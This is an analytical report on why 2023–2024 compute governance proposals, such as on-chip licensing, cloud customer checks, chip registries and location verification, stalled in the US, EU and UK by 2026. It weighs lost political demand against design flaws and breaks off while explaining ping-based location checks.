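# Why compute governance stalled: lost political demand or flaws in the design

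## What was proposed, and what are the two explanations for why it stalled?

Compute governance means governing artificial intelligence (AI) through its computing power, or "compute", by controlling or monitoring the chips and data centres that developers use to build and run it. In 2023 and 2024 a fairly small circle of researchers at universities, think tanks and AI companies published detailed plans for chips that could report or limit their own use, identity checks on the largest customers of cloud companies, and a register of who owns each advanced chip. The United States had already restricted sales of the most capable AI chips to China in October 2022, and it updated those restrictions a year later. Most of the researchers' proposals beyond such export controls stalled.

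There are two competing explanations for why compute governance stalled. On the lost-demand explanation, the proposals were workable but stalled because political support fell in 2025, when US policy turned towards competitiveness. On the design-flaw explanation, the proposals had costs and technical gaps that would have stopped them anyway, and the 2025 policy change only exposed these. If the first explanation is right, the existing designs can be used once support returns, whereas the second implies that waiting will achieve nothing unless somebody improves them.

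### Why chips attract regulators

A developer needs data, algorithms and compute to make an AI model. Data and algorithms are information, so anyone with a copy can make another. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. Chips are easier to regulate because they are physical objects.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names four properties of large-scale computing that matter for governing it. It is detectable, because a big training run needs thousands of specialised chips in a building that draws a great deal of power. The paper cites an estimate of around 140 data centres in the largest class in 2023. Computing is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and countable, because chips come in whole numbers and have measurable speeds.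 Finally, its supply is concentrated in a few firms. TSMC of Taiwan had about 90 per cent of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020, the Dutch firm ASML was the only maker of the lithography machines that TSMC relied on, and Nvidia designed over 90 per cent of the graphics processors in data centres. A handful of governments could therefore regulate almost the whole supply.

The same paper describes several limits. Spotting a data centre from above does not reveal what its chips are doing. Each year, better algorithms reach a given level of ability with fewer operations and a dollar buys more operations. Developers may also learn to spread one training run over many small sites. Some worrying models need little computing. AlphaFold 2, for example, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundredth of the training compute of GPT-4. Compute governance was always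 aimed at the largest general-purpose models.

### The three families of proposals

A hardware mechanism is a feature in a chip, its firmware (the built-in software that controls it) or its server that reports, limits or proves something about how the chip is used. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes one example, offline licensing, in which each licence is a cryptographic key that works as a temporary password and unlocks a fixed amount of computation. Once the chip has done that much work, it shuts down or slows until the operator obtains another licence. A smuggled chip would run out of licences and lose most of its value.

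*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), the earliest of the founding texts, proposed a way for inspectors to catch a company or government that trained a model in breach of agreed rules. Firmware on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The developer would keep a record of every training run, including its data, its settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would check a random sample of chips to see whether the recorded training runs would have produced the snapshots on them. Chip-producing countries would track each chip so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

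Random sampling keeps the inspections manageable. Suppose a forbidden run used one chip in every hundred, and the log of any chip involved would reveal it. An inspector who read the logs of 300 randomly chosen chips would miss the run only about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The difficulty is making sure that the logs would reveal the run. Shavit expected state hackers to try to cheat, and presented the design as a set of open problems whose solution would be enough to make it work. In 2023, buyers already had hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features the plan needed.

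*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the most direct request to the US government. It mainly proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless it had current firmware and, where the rules required one, a current operating licence. CNAS wanted the White House to set up a working group under the federal standards agency, NIST, to get such features into all export-controlled AI chips, and the Commerce Department to promise chip firms better access to foreign markets in return for building these features. It also proposed a public prize for finding security holes in existing chips. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop adequate security. It suggested starting sooner with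 simple licences, delivered by firmware update, for chips bound for places with a high risk of smuggling.

The same year, the research organisation RAND published a report by Kulp and colleagues with two concrete designs, which Ansari summarises in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Under the first, offline licensing, a chip would drop to 1 per cent of its performance when its licence expired. The second, called Fixed Set, would let a chip exchange data at full speed only with a preauthorised group of other chips, so that a buyer could not wire thousands together to train a frontier model. Another paper from that spring, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024), argued that existing chips could potentially support a minimal form of offline licensing within a year if they had certain fairly common security features.

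Cloud customer checks apply a banking rule to computing. Most developers rent chips from companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so a buyer who can't get chips because of export controls can rent the same computing power over a network. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government make cloud providers identify any customer whose total computing crosses a threshold, initially set at about the amount used for GPT-4. Providers would verify the company and its ultimate owners, watch for large changes in use, keep records, and report customers who matched a high-risk profile. Providers already count chip-hours for billing, so they would not need to look at customers' code or data. Egan and Heim also noted that customers might split one large project into several small ones, as people once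 split bank deposits to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold.

A chip registry, one of the three families of proposals, is a record of each advanced chip, its owner and its transfers from factory to disposal. In the version that Sastry and colleagues sketch, producers, sellers and resellers report every transfer to a ledger, and auditors search the ledger for diversion, the movement of an exported chip to a user or country its licence does not allow. The hardware proposals depend on a registry. Shavit's inspections fail if a developer owns chips the inspector does not know about, and CNAS noted that on-chip mechanisms would need some way to track who owns the chips. But Sastry and colleagues wrote that how to give each chip a cheap physical identifier without damaging it was still "an open question".

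The paper by Sastry and colleagues sets out twelve illustrative mechanisms, from the registry to a system in which several parties must approve a large training run before it can start. Unlike CNAS, it did not call for their adoption, and its nineteen authors disagreed about which, if any, were desirable. They did urge guardrails, such as exempting consumer devices and periodically reviewing the scope of controls.

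### What became policy

Two parts of the wider programme became law or regulation. One was export controls, though these came before every text described above, and much of the research was meant to make them more precise or easier to enforce. The other was the compute threshold, a rule that applies once a model's training passes a set number of operations. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to notify the government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A new administration revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk.

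The other proposals made less progress. The executive order included cloud customer checks, but only for foreign customers. On hardware, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, got only as far as requesting public comment in 2023 on technical ways to stop buyers from combining chips into large clusters. No government set up the chip registry.

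The measures that passed regulate a sale or rely on a number that the developer reports. None required a firm to build anything new into a chip, and none included an independent way to check the reported number, as Ansari points out. This fits either explanation, because less demanding measures pass when political support is moderate and also when more demanding ones do not work.

### The case for lost demand

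The strongest case for the lost-demand explanation starts with how much of the required technology and data already existed. Chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia had many of the features that on-chip governance requires. Apple uses such features to keep unauthorised applications off the iPhone, and Google uses them to check remotely that nobody has tampered with chips in its data centres. Cloud providers already had the necessary billing data. Egan and Heim expected their scheme to affect a small number of customers at a few well-resourced companies. One of these companies, Microsoft, had called for customer checks.

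The remaining work was engineering, which was expected to take a few years. A chip firm has little reason to harden a licensing module that no regulator requires and no customer wants, so the unfinished state of the hardware in 2025 may be a result of weak demand and not evidence that the idea was bad. Shavit wrote in 2023 that the technical means should be ready in case the political will appeared.

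This argument is a reconstruction, and the papers closest to it do not use it to explain the events of 2025. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that countries could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made serious efforts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) judges that verifying many international agreements is probably feasible even at short notice, given substantial political will, because human inspectors can often stand in for missing technology. But it also says that most of the approaches it surveyed need years of research first. Because it assumes political will, it cannot show that a lack of it stalled compute governance.

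### The case for a design flaw

Proponents' own statements support the view that the design was flawed. Sastry and colleagues call enforcement through chips "highly speculative" and say its feasibility is unproven. CNAS conceded that commercial security features do not usually have to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. Smugglers and hostile states would be attackers of this kind, and a mechanism they can defeat adds cost for honest buyers while doing little to stop them.

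Even a mechanism that works creates new risks. A remote off-switch would give hackers a target, and a government office that collected reports on who is training what would attract spies. Foreign customers may also buy elsewhere. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, argues that the more buyers associate US chips with built-in enforcement, the more room opens for suppliers in countries such as France, Germany and Israel. On this explanation, officials who examined the proposals closely would have balked in any year, and 2025 was only the occasion.

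Ansari, a computing researcher at the University of Chester, comes closest to holding this view. Ansari compared twenty hardware mechanisms and found that the ones international treaties most need are the least mature. Ansari also criticises policy writers for invoking "hardware kill switches" and similar mechanisms without asking whether anyone could build them. These are judgements about engineering, and using them to explain why a government dropped a measure is again a reconstruction. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disabling is political, since many states will not accept a foreign power that can switch off their chips. That objection still belongs under the design-flaw explanation, because it would exist whoever was in office in Washington.

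These sources overlap, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. Egan and Heim are also among the Sastry paper's nineteen authors, and later writers on both sides cite the CNAS estimate of 18 months to four years.

### A simple model of demand and cost

In a rough model of the dispute, a measure passes when the political demand for it, D, is greater than its drawbacks, C. D is how much the people able to adopt the measure will put up with to have it. C combines the money spent, lost sales, lost privacy, new security risks, and the chance that the measure will not work.

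Everyone agrees that D was less than C for most of these measures in 2025. They disagree about what would have happened in two hypothetical cases. In the first, the designs are unchanged and demand stays at its 2024 level. In the second, demand falls as it did, but researchers have a better and cheaper design ready. If lost demand fully explains the stall, a measure would have passed only in the first case; if design flaws fully explain it, only in the second. Two mixed answers are also possible.

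| Old design, 2024's demand continues | Better design, 2025's demand | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | Lost demand |
| Fails | Passes | Design flaw |
| Passes | Passes | Either change would have been enough |
| Fails | Fails | The measure needed both changes |

The answer may differ across the three families. For example, cloud customer checks could belong in the top row and on-chip licensing in the bottom row.

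The year 2024 is a weak test of how the old designs would fare under that year's demand. Most of the measures did not pass, but a year is a short time in rulemaking and shorter still in chip design. Counting from the CNAS report of January 2024, its most optimistic estimate of eighteen months ends in July 2025, and four years ends in January 2028. Support in 2024, however strong, could not have put a finished security module into chips before the political turn. It could have led to a funded programme, a draft rule or a firm deadline, so those are the things to look for in the record.

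The model also treats D and C as separate, but they affect each other. Sustained demand brings funding for research that lowers cost, and high costs create opponents who reduce demand. This makes lobbying hard to classify. If a chip maker persuades officials to drop a measure because the measure would reduce its sales, both falling demand and a cost built into the design are causes, and which one a writer names is partly a matter of taste.

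Ordinary delay fits neither explanation. An agency that wants a sound rule must still draft it, publish it, collect comments and revise it, and an election can come before it finishes. The rule then fails even though D is greater than C. The new government may decline to revive it for lack of interest, which will look like lost demand to anyone who sees only the outcome.

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, is a design for a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and checks what it does. According to the newsletter article *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, FlexHEG projects received about $4 million from two philanthropic funders in November 2024 and demonstrated an early prototype that month, but none were active when the article was written. It attributes this to weak incentives to adopt such hardware and the cost of developing a product that earns little revenue.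 A government mandate would have supplied the incentive, so the case slightly favours the lost-demand explanation, although FlexHEG never had a mandate to lose.

### Four tests

Nobody can rerun 2025, so we have to choose between the explanations by looking in four places for the evidence each would have left behind.

Timing is the simplest way to tell the two explanations apart. If a measure had stalled before January 2025, later events cannot have caused it to stall. Missing hardware proves nothing here, for the reason just given, so the evidence has to come from steps an agency controls, such as convening the working group, funding the research, or writing the draft. In December 2024 CNAS was still setting out the case in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, which it labelled a working paper. If an agency showed no sign of taking these steps for a long time before January 2025,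 that counts against lost demand, though slow procedure could also explain the delay.

The two explanations also predict different patterns across mechanisms. A general fall in political support should have set back every measure at once, whether or not it was ready, while design problems should have stopped the immature measures and let the mature ones continue. A useful comparison is between cloud customer checks, which use data that providers already hold, and on-chip metering of computation. The survival of export controls, the most developed measure, is weak evidence for the design explanation because they also served rivalry with China, and demand for that did not fall along with demand for AI safety rules.

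The reasons decision-makers gave are hard to trust, because someone who no longer wants a measure will naturally talk about its costs. Officials who cite burdens on industry, security holes or the reaction of foreign buyers are describing a design flaw, while those who cite new priorities are describing lost demand. Statements made against the speaker's own interest deserve the most weight, such as a supporter's admission that a mechanism was not ready or an opponent's concession that it would have worked.

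The last kind of evidence is what happened when demand partly returned in 2026, which is the closest thing to an experiment. If legislators passed the 2024 designs more or less unchanged, that considerably strengthens the lost-demand explanation. If they passed only narrower and cheaper versions, or wanted to act but found nothing usable, that strengthens the design-flaw explanation. Technology also improved in the meantime, so a measure may have passed in 2026 because it had become better. Distinguishing the effect of renewed demand from that of a better measure requires comparing the later text with the original proposal, provision by provision.

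## What had stalled before 2025, and what did the 2025 policy change stop?

When Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025, one requirement to report on AI computing was in force, two rules were in draft, and one large export rule was legally final but nobody had to comply with it yet. The Biden administration had never proposed requiring operating licences on chips or creating a register of all advanced chips, so the change of government cannot have stopped those two measures, though it may have prevented a later attempt. The effect of the change on the other measures is easier to trace because officials published the orders and some of their reasons.

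### Reporting by developers and data-centre owners

Executive Order 14110, which set the American compute threshold in October 2023, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting information from AI developers and owners of large computing clusters. Developers of the largest general-purpose models had to report their training plans, how they protected the finished weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model (Federal Register, 2023). Cluster owners had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

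A cluster counted as large if its machines sat in one data centre, exchanged data at more than 100 gigabits per second and had a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, such a cluster would reach the order's threshold for training runs, 10^26 operations, in about twelve days. Real training runs fall well short of the theoretical maximum, so a month is more realistic. The reporting duty therefore covered roughly the sites that could train a reportable model within weeks. It was the closest the United States came to a national record of AI computing, although it covered sites rather than individual chips.

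BIS met the deadline, issuing a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to the companies it had identified as building or planning such models. According to KSL's *Trump signs executive order on developing artificial intelligence 'free from ideological bias'*, makers of the most powerful models had to share details with the government until Trump rescinded the requirement.

BIS then proposed turning its one-off survey into a standing rule, in a draft published in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024. The draft relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Each quarter, companies would email BIS if they were carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. BIS would send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them.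 The draft also dropped the condition that a cluster's machines sit in one data centre, so that companies could not avoid the threshold by splitting a cluster across several sites.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms, and that responding would take them a combined 5,000 hours a year. Spread over 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. BIS has some incentive to underestimate the burden of its own paperwork, but five times as many hours would still be trivial for a firm that can afford a cluster of this size.

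Before the election, Omaar (2024) objected to the use of computing thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank. But the timetable gives no sign that objections had stopped the rule. Comments closed on 11 October 2024, which left BIS 101 days to read them, revise the text and get it through review before the change of government. That is a short time for any rule, so the unfinished draft looks like ordinary delay. BIS had taken more than ten months after the order to produce that draft, probably because the survey was already supplying the information. BIS also left unfinished a January 2024 draft that would have made cloud companies identify their foreign customers.

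### The AI Diffusion Rule

In the Biden administration's last week, BIS issued the administration's most ambitious chip measure, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (Federal Register, 2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It was an interim final rule, which takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it and until 15 January 2026 to meet some of the security requirements. US law allows BIS to issue export controls without first publishing a draft, which helps explain why it finished this rule and not the much simpler reporting rule.

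The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, but eased that requirement for some buyers. Eighteen close partners could get chips fairly freely, while China and other countries under a US arms embargo faced a presumption of denial. BIS capped exports to every other country by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, has a TPP of about 15,800, so the cap of 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027 equalled about 50,000 H100s. A government could double its cap by giving the US government assurances. A single buyer could receive 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

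Larger operators could apply to become "validated end users", companies that BIS approves in advance. A company validated for one country could install chips totalling up to 5.06 billion TPP there by 2027, or about 320,000 H100s. US cloud companies with worldwide approval had to keep at least half of their AI computing in the United States and could put no more than 7 per cent of it in any one country outside the partner group.

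Several conditions for validated users came close to the mechanisms researchers had described as missing. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the full text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, includes a passage on location verification, which means checking that a chip is where its export licence says it should be. Companies seeking approval for a single country had to give an overview of their ability to verify that chips had not left it, for example "from the ping times to nearby secure servers". A ping time is how long a signal takes to reach a machine and return, which puts an upper limit on how far away the machine can be. BIS required only a description and set no standard of accuracy, and an applicant could apparently have proposed a quite different method.

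The rule also included much of a chip registry, but only for these companies. Twice a year, each validated user had to report the quantities and types of chips it had bought, moved and installed at each facility, along with those lost to damage, failure, relocation or resale. It also had to maintain a chain of custody during shipping, report any theft or tampering within 30 days, and dispose of old chips in a way that others could verify. The rule required counts of chips but not a unique identity for each one. This let BIS avoid the identifier problem that Sastry and colleagues had left open, but would have made it harder for an auditor to prove that a smuggled chip came from a particular data centre.

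The rule required validated users to install "software and hardware mechanisms to detect and defeat tampering" by January 2026. These would have protected chips from interference, but would not have metered computation, enforced a licence or limited which other chips a buyer could connect.

BIS asked the public for technical ideas in 2023, wrote a 41-page rule on AI chips at the start of 2025, and left out offline licensing and every other on-chip limit. The administration also had not convened the working group under NIST that CNAS had asked for a year earlier. Under the timing test, this counts against the lost-demand explanation for on-chip licensing, though not decisively, since the officials who wrote the rule may have intended a second one. But they chose a location check that works with existing chips, and records that companies could keep in a spreadsheet, as one would expect from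 people who wanted control over chips and thought the more elaborate hardware was not ready.

### What the new administration stopped, and why

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Biden's AI order, on his first day in office through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025). People often attribute the revocation to Executive Order 14179, which he signed three days later. Biden's AI order was one of 78 orders and memoranda that Executive Order 14148 revoked. The purpose section of Executive Order 14148 criticises diversity programmes, border policy and climate regulation but never mentions AI, so it offers no evidence that anyone had examined the reporting scheme and found it defective.

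The second order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), made it policy to sustain and enhance "America's global AI dominance". It directed senior officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with that goal. Fortune (2025) noted that the order did not name the policies it treated as harmful. The draft reporting rule no longer had a presidential instruction behind it, but the Defense Production Act remained available, so BIS could have finished some version of the rule if the new leadership had wanted one.

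In a fact sheet quoted in DLA Piper's *White House AI executive order sets its sights on free market innovation* (2025), the White House also argued that Biden's order imposed "onerous and unnecessary government control" and "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" that would stifle private innovation and threaten American technological leadership.

The Diffusion Rule lasted another four months. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told enforcement staff to ignore it in the meantime. Some lawyers had expected the rule to last longer. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a client alert of 30 January, advised companies to prepare because the rule reflected "policy drivers that will continue to motivate Trump Administration officials".

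The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announcement *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gives three reasons for the decision: the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, called the Biden policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive". BIS promised a replacement, but none had appeared by January 2026.

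Almost all of these reasons concern competitiveness or burden, rather than whether the rules could work. The officials said that America had to win and that the rules were too burdensome. Kessler's phrase criticises the design, but only in general terms. Nobody in these statements argued that ping times could not locate a chip, that data centres could not count their hardware, or that developers could not calculate how many operations a training run used.

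Complaints about cost fit either explanation, so it matters whether the costs were real. The complaint is hard to credit for the reporting rule, because fifteen rich companies answering questionnaires would not have threatened American leadership. But the Diffusion Rule was burdensome, even if everything it required was worthwhile. Validated data centres needed windowless server areas, either round-the-clock guard patrols or an alarm system with a fifteen-minute response, and a yearly security assessment by an outside firm. Exporters would have had to track quotas by country, company and calendar quarter.

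The rule's design also caused diplomatic problems. The list of eighteen partners included only ten of the European Union's 27 members and left out Poland, Portugal and Greece, all members of NATO. Any administration would have heard complaints about this, so the country tiers are a fair example of a design flaw. BIS could have fixed it by editing the list, but the department set aside the entire rule, including the chip accounts and the question about location, which had little to do with which countries were in the top tier.

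Officials also did not wait for the evidence they had asked for. The comment period ran until 15 May, and the Federal Register (2025) records 67 comments. If the department had mainly wanted to repair the rule, it would probably have waited until the deadline passed and read them.

The new administration was willing to burden exporters in order to keep chips from China, but not in order to ration chips among friendly countries or watch over American developers. On the day the administration dropped the Diffusion Rule, BIS issued guidance on how companies should guard against diversion and on the consequences of letting Chinese developers use American chips. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* found that this guidance increased what companies had to check about their customers.

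### Chip sales to China and the GAIN AI Act

Even controls on China loosened during 2025, though not steadily. In April the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip designed to stay under the 2023 limits. It reversed course in July, and in August it agreed to grant licences in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent going to the government. In January 2026 BIS replaced the presumption of denial for chips of this class with case-by-case review.

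The concession was large because the H200 has about the same TPP as the H100, more than three times the level of 4,800 at which the 2023 rules control a chip on speed alone. The officials who defended it, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and White House adviser David Sacks, did so on competitiveness grounds. They argued that Chinese developers who build on American chips will be slower to switch to those of Huawei, China's leading chip designer. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the H200, came closest to claiming that the export controls were unworkable. In May 2025 he called them a failure because they had spurred Chinese rivals. That market response is a serious point about controls on sales, but it has little bearing on whether a chip can report its location.

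The new policy also came with more checks. BIS made licences for the H200 conditional on independent testing in the United States and on buyers screening who used the chips remotely. This makes some sense, because once a government allows some sales to a country, finding a chip there is no longer evidence of a breach, as it would be under a total ban. The government then needs to know which chip went where, which makes a registry or a location check more useful.

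Congress tried to push in the other direction with the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chip companies to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China or other countries of concern. In October 2025 the Senate included it in its version of the annual defence authorisation act (NDAA), which gave it a good chance of becoming law because Congress nearly always passes the NDAA. Microsoft and Amazon, which buy many of Nvidia's chips and would have had priority over foreign buyers, supported the provision. Nvidia lobbied hard against it, arguing that American customers were not short of chips and that the bill would restrict competition around the world. White House officials also wanted it removed. In early December Huang met Trump and Republican senators in Washington, and a few days later negotiators for the two chambers published a final text without the provision.

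The GAIN AI Act was not one of the 2023 and 2024 proposals, so its defeat is weaker evidence that Nvidia killed compute governance than writers sometimes claim. The act regulated the sequence in which a company fills its orders and would have required no new technology. Its defeat does show that a simple measure with a majority in one chamber could still fail in 2025 because the largest chip company and the White House opposed it. So even a perfect design for on-chip licensing would probably have failed that year, since Nvidia would have disliked it at least as much.

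### The recommendation that fits neither explanation easily

On 23 July 2025, ten weeks after dropping the Diffusion Rule, the administration published its AI Action Plan. Paul Hastings' *White House releases AI Action Plan* counts over 90 policy actions, with an emphasis on deregulation, infrastructure and American leadership abroad. One was to explore using new and existing location verification features on advanced AI chips to make sure the chips were not in countries of concern. The plan assigned this to the Commerce Department, the White House science office and the National Security Council, working with industry. It also recommended closer monitoring of places where chips were likely to be diverted, and new controls on components for chip-making machines.

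This fits poorly with the lost-demand explanation, because political support for tracking chips did not collapse in 2025 and appears to have grown in Congress. The government had turned to competitiveness and had just thrown out a rule that mentioned ping times, yet its main statement of AI policy endorsed one of the hardware proposals. Legislators from both parties wanted to go further. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) reported that they had introduced the Chip Security Act in the Senate and the House in May 2025 to make such a mechanism compulsory on export-controlled chips.

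The explanation can still hold if "demand" is divided by purpose. Support fell for measures meant mainly to oversee American developers or manage the worldwide spread of AI. Support for keeping chips away from China held up better, and location verification served both that aim and the export drive. On the same day as the plan, Trump signed an order to promote exports of complete packages of American AI technology, including chips. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025) specifies that these packages must comply with export controls. A country that wants to sell far more chips without losing track of them has good reason to want a location check. This version is narrower and more credible than the original. Its weakness is that anyone can rescue a theory about demand by inventing a new category of demand for each measure that survives.

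The recommendation also weakens the design-flaw explanation, because officials with no loyalty to the Biden programme thought location verification was worth pursuing. A first version soon followed. According to Modern Diplomacy's *Nvidia Develops Location-Tracking Tech to Combat AI Chip Smuggling* (2025), by December Nvidia had developed software that estimates which country a chip is in from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. The software uses security features that the chips already have, and customers would get it as an optional update.

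An optional update is of limited use against smugglers, who won't install it. That weakness comes from the lack of a legal requirement, which only a government can impose. Officials may well have chosen the word "explore" because they doubted that the technology was ready for a mandate, which would support the design-flaw explanation. The plan set no deadline, and as of January 2026 the Chip Security Act had not become law. The word may also have been a compromise between officials who wanted a mandate and others who were listening to Nvidia, which publicly opposed anything it regarded as a backdoor in its chips.

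### The EU and the UK

Trump's orders had no legal force in the EU or the UK, so if American politics was the main obstacle, the missing measures should have made more progress there.

The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will pass the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. This duty began to apply on 2 August 2025, just over six months after the United States abandoned its own version. The European law never required developers to report clusters, but the two measures asked for similar information by a similar method. The contrast is therefore good evidence that reporting was workable and that the United States gave it up for political reasons.

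By January 2026, neither the EU nor the UK required any of the other mechanisms: on-chip licences, location verification, a chip registry, or special identity checks on customers who rent computing for AI training. The British government had promised in July 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill partly to align with the Trump administration, so the UK's inaction was not fully independent of US policy.

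Europe has some excuse on hardware mechanisms, because it does not make the chips. It has ASML and the British processor designer Arm, but no European company is a leading supplier of AI chips for data centres, and a regulator in Brussels cannot easily direct the work of Nvidia's engineers in California. The EU can, however, set conditions for selling in Europe. Since December 2024 it has required new phones to have a USB-C charging port, and hardly any of the companies affected are European. But phone makers need their European customers, whereas in 2025 Nvidia had more orders for its best chips than it could fill, and European governments were competing to attract those chips.

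The excuse fails for a registry, which needs cooperation only from owners of chips located in Europe. EU law already makes operators of data centres above 500 kilowatts report their energy use to a central database. Adding the number and type of AI chips to those reports would be a modest change. The excuse also fails for cloud customer checks, because European law already regulates American cloud companies that operate in Europe.

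Something other than the lack of chipmakers must therefore explain why Europe did not pursue these measures. Perhaps officials judged them too costly, though they published no such assessment. A simpler explanation is that they had little reason to want them. The registry and the location check were designed largely to enforce American export controls, and Europe was a buyer subject to those controls, with most EU member states in the Diffusion Rule's second tier. Europe would gain little from helping the United States track its chips, and it had good reason to dislike chips that a foreign government could disable. If so, Europe had no demand for these measures to lose in 2025, and the comparison is much more informative about developer reporting than about hardware.

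### The record, measure by measure

The table's last column covers only the evidence from timing, stated reasons and the European comparison. "Weakly" marks measures that stalled before January 2025 but had been publicly proposed so recently that slow procedure could also explain the stall.

| Measure | January 2025 | January 2026 | Explanation favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting by developers and cluster owners | Survey in operation, quarterly rule in draft | Order revoked, draft never finished | Lost demand; the EU applied a similar duty to developers |
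| Diffusion Rule's country caps | Final, with compliance due in May | Not enforced, no replacement | Mostly lost demand, though the country tiers were a real design flaw |
| Twice-yearly chip accounts from approved data centres | Final, as part of the Diffusion Rule | Not enforced | Lost demand |
| Registry of every advanced chip | No draft rule | No draft rule | Design flaw, weakly |
| On-chip licences and limits on use | Public comment sought in 2023, no draft rule | No draft rule | Design flaw, weakly |
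| Location verification | One item in an application under the Diffusion Rule | Recommended in the Action Plan, bill pending, optional Nvidia software developed | Neither in its simple form; support survived, but not enough for a mandate |
| Cloud customer checks | Draft rule for foreign customers | Draft still not final | Undecided on timing alone |
| Export controls on AI chips for China | In force | In force, but looser | Lost demand for strict limits |
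| GAIN AI Act | Not yet introduced | Removed from the NDAA | Lost demand, with heavy lobbying by the firm that would have borne the cost |
| Hardware mechanisms or a chip registry in the EU and UK | None | None | Neither; demand was never strong |

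## How well can regulators know where an exported chip is?

Of the hardware proposals from 2023 and 2024, location verification had advanced furthest by the end of 2025, with a recommendation in the AI Action Plan, a bill in Congress and working software from Nvidia. It is therefore a good proposal to examine for design flaws. If the check works reasonably well, its slow progress must have a political or administrative cause. Serious gaps would have given officials in any administration reason to hesitate. A location check also requires a record of where each chip should be, which no government has built.

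Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing power. Smuggling is hard to stop partly because a chip can be diverted each time it is sold. Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that most American AI chips are made outside the United States, and that a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user.

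US authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of AI chips that they thought likely to end up in China, according to a Reuters investigation quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker can follow a crate, but it doesn't help regulators find the servers once a buyer has unpacked them, used them for a year and resold them.

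### How a ping limits distance

Ping-based location verification measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server, whose position the regulator knows, sends the chip a random number called a challenge and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with a private key, a secret code inside the chip, and sends the signed reply back. The server then stops the clock and checks the signature. A valid signature shows which chip answered, and because the number was unpredictable, nobody could have prepared the reply in advance.

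The delay before a chip replies to a server limits how far away the chip can be, because a signal in optical fibre travels only about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server.

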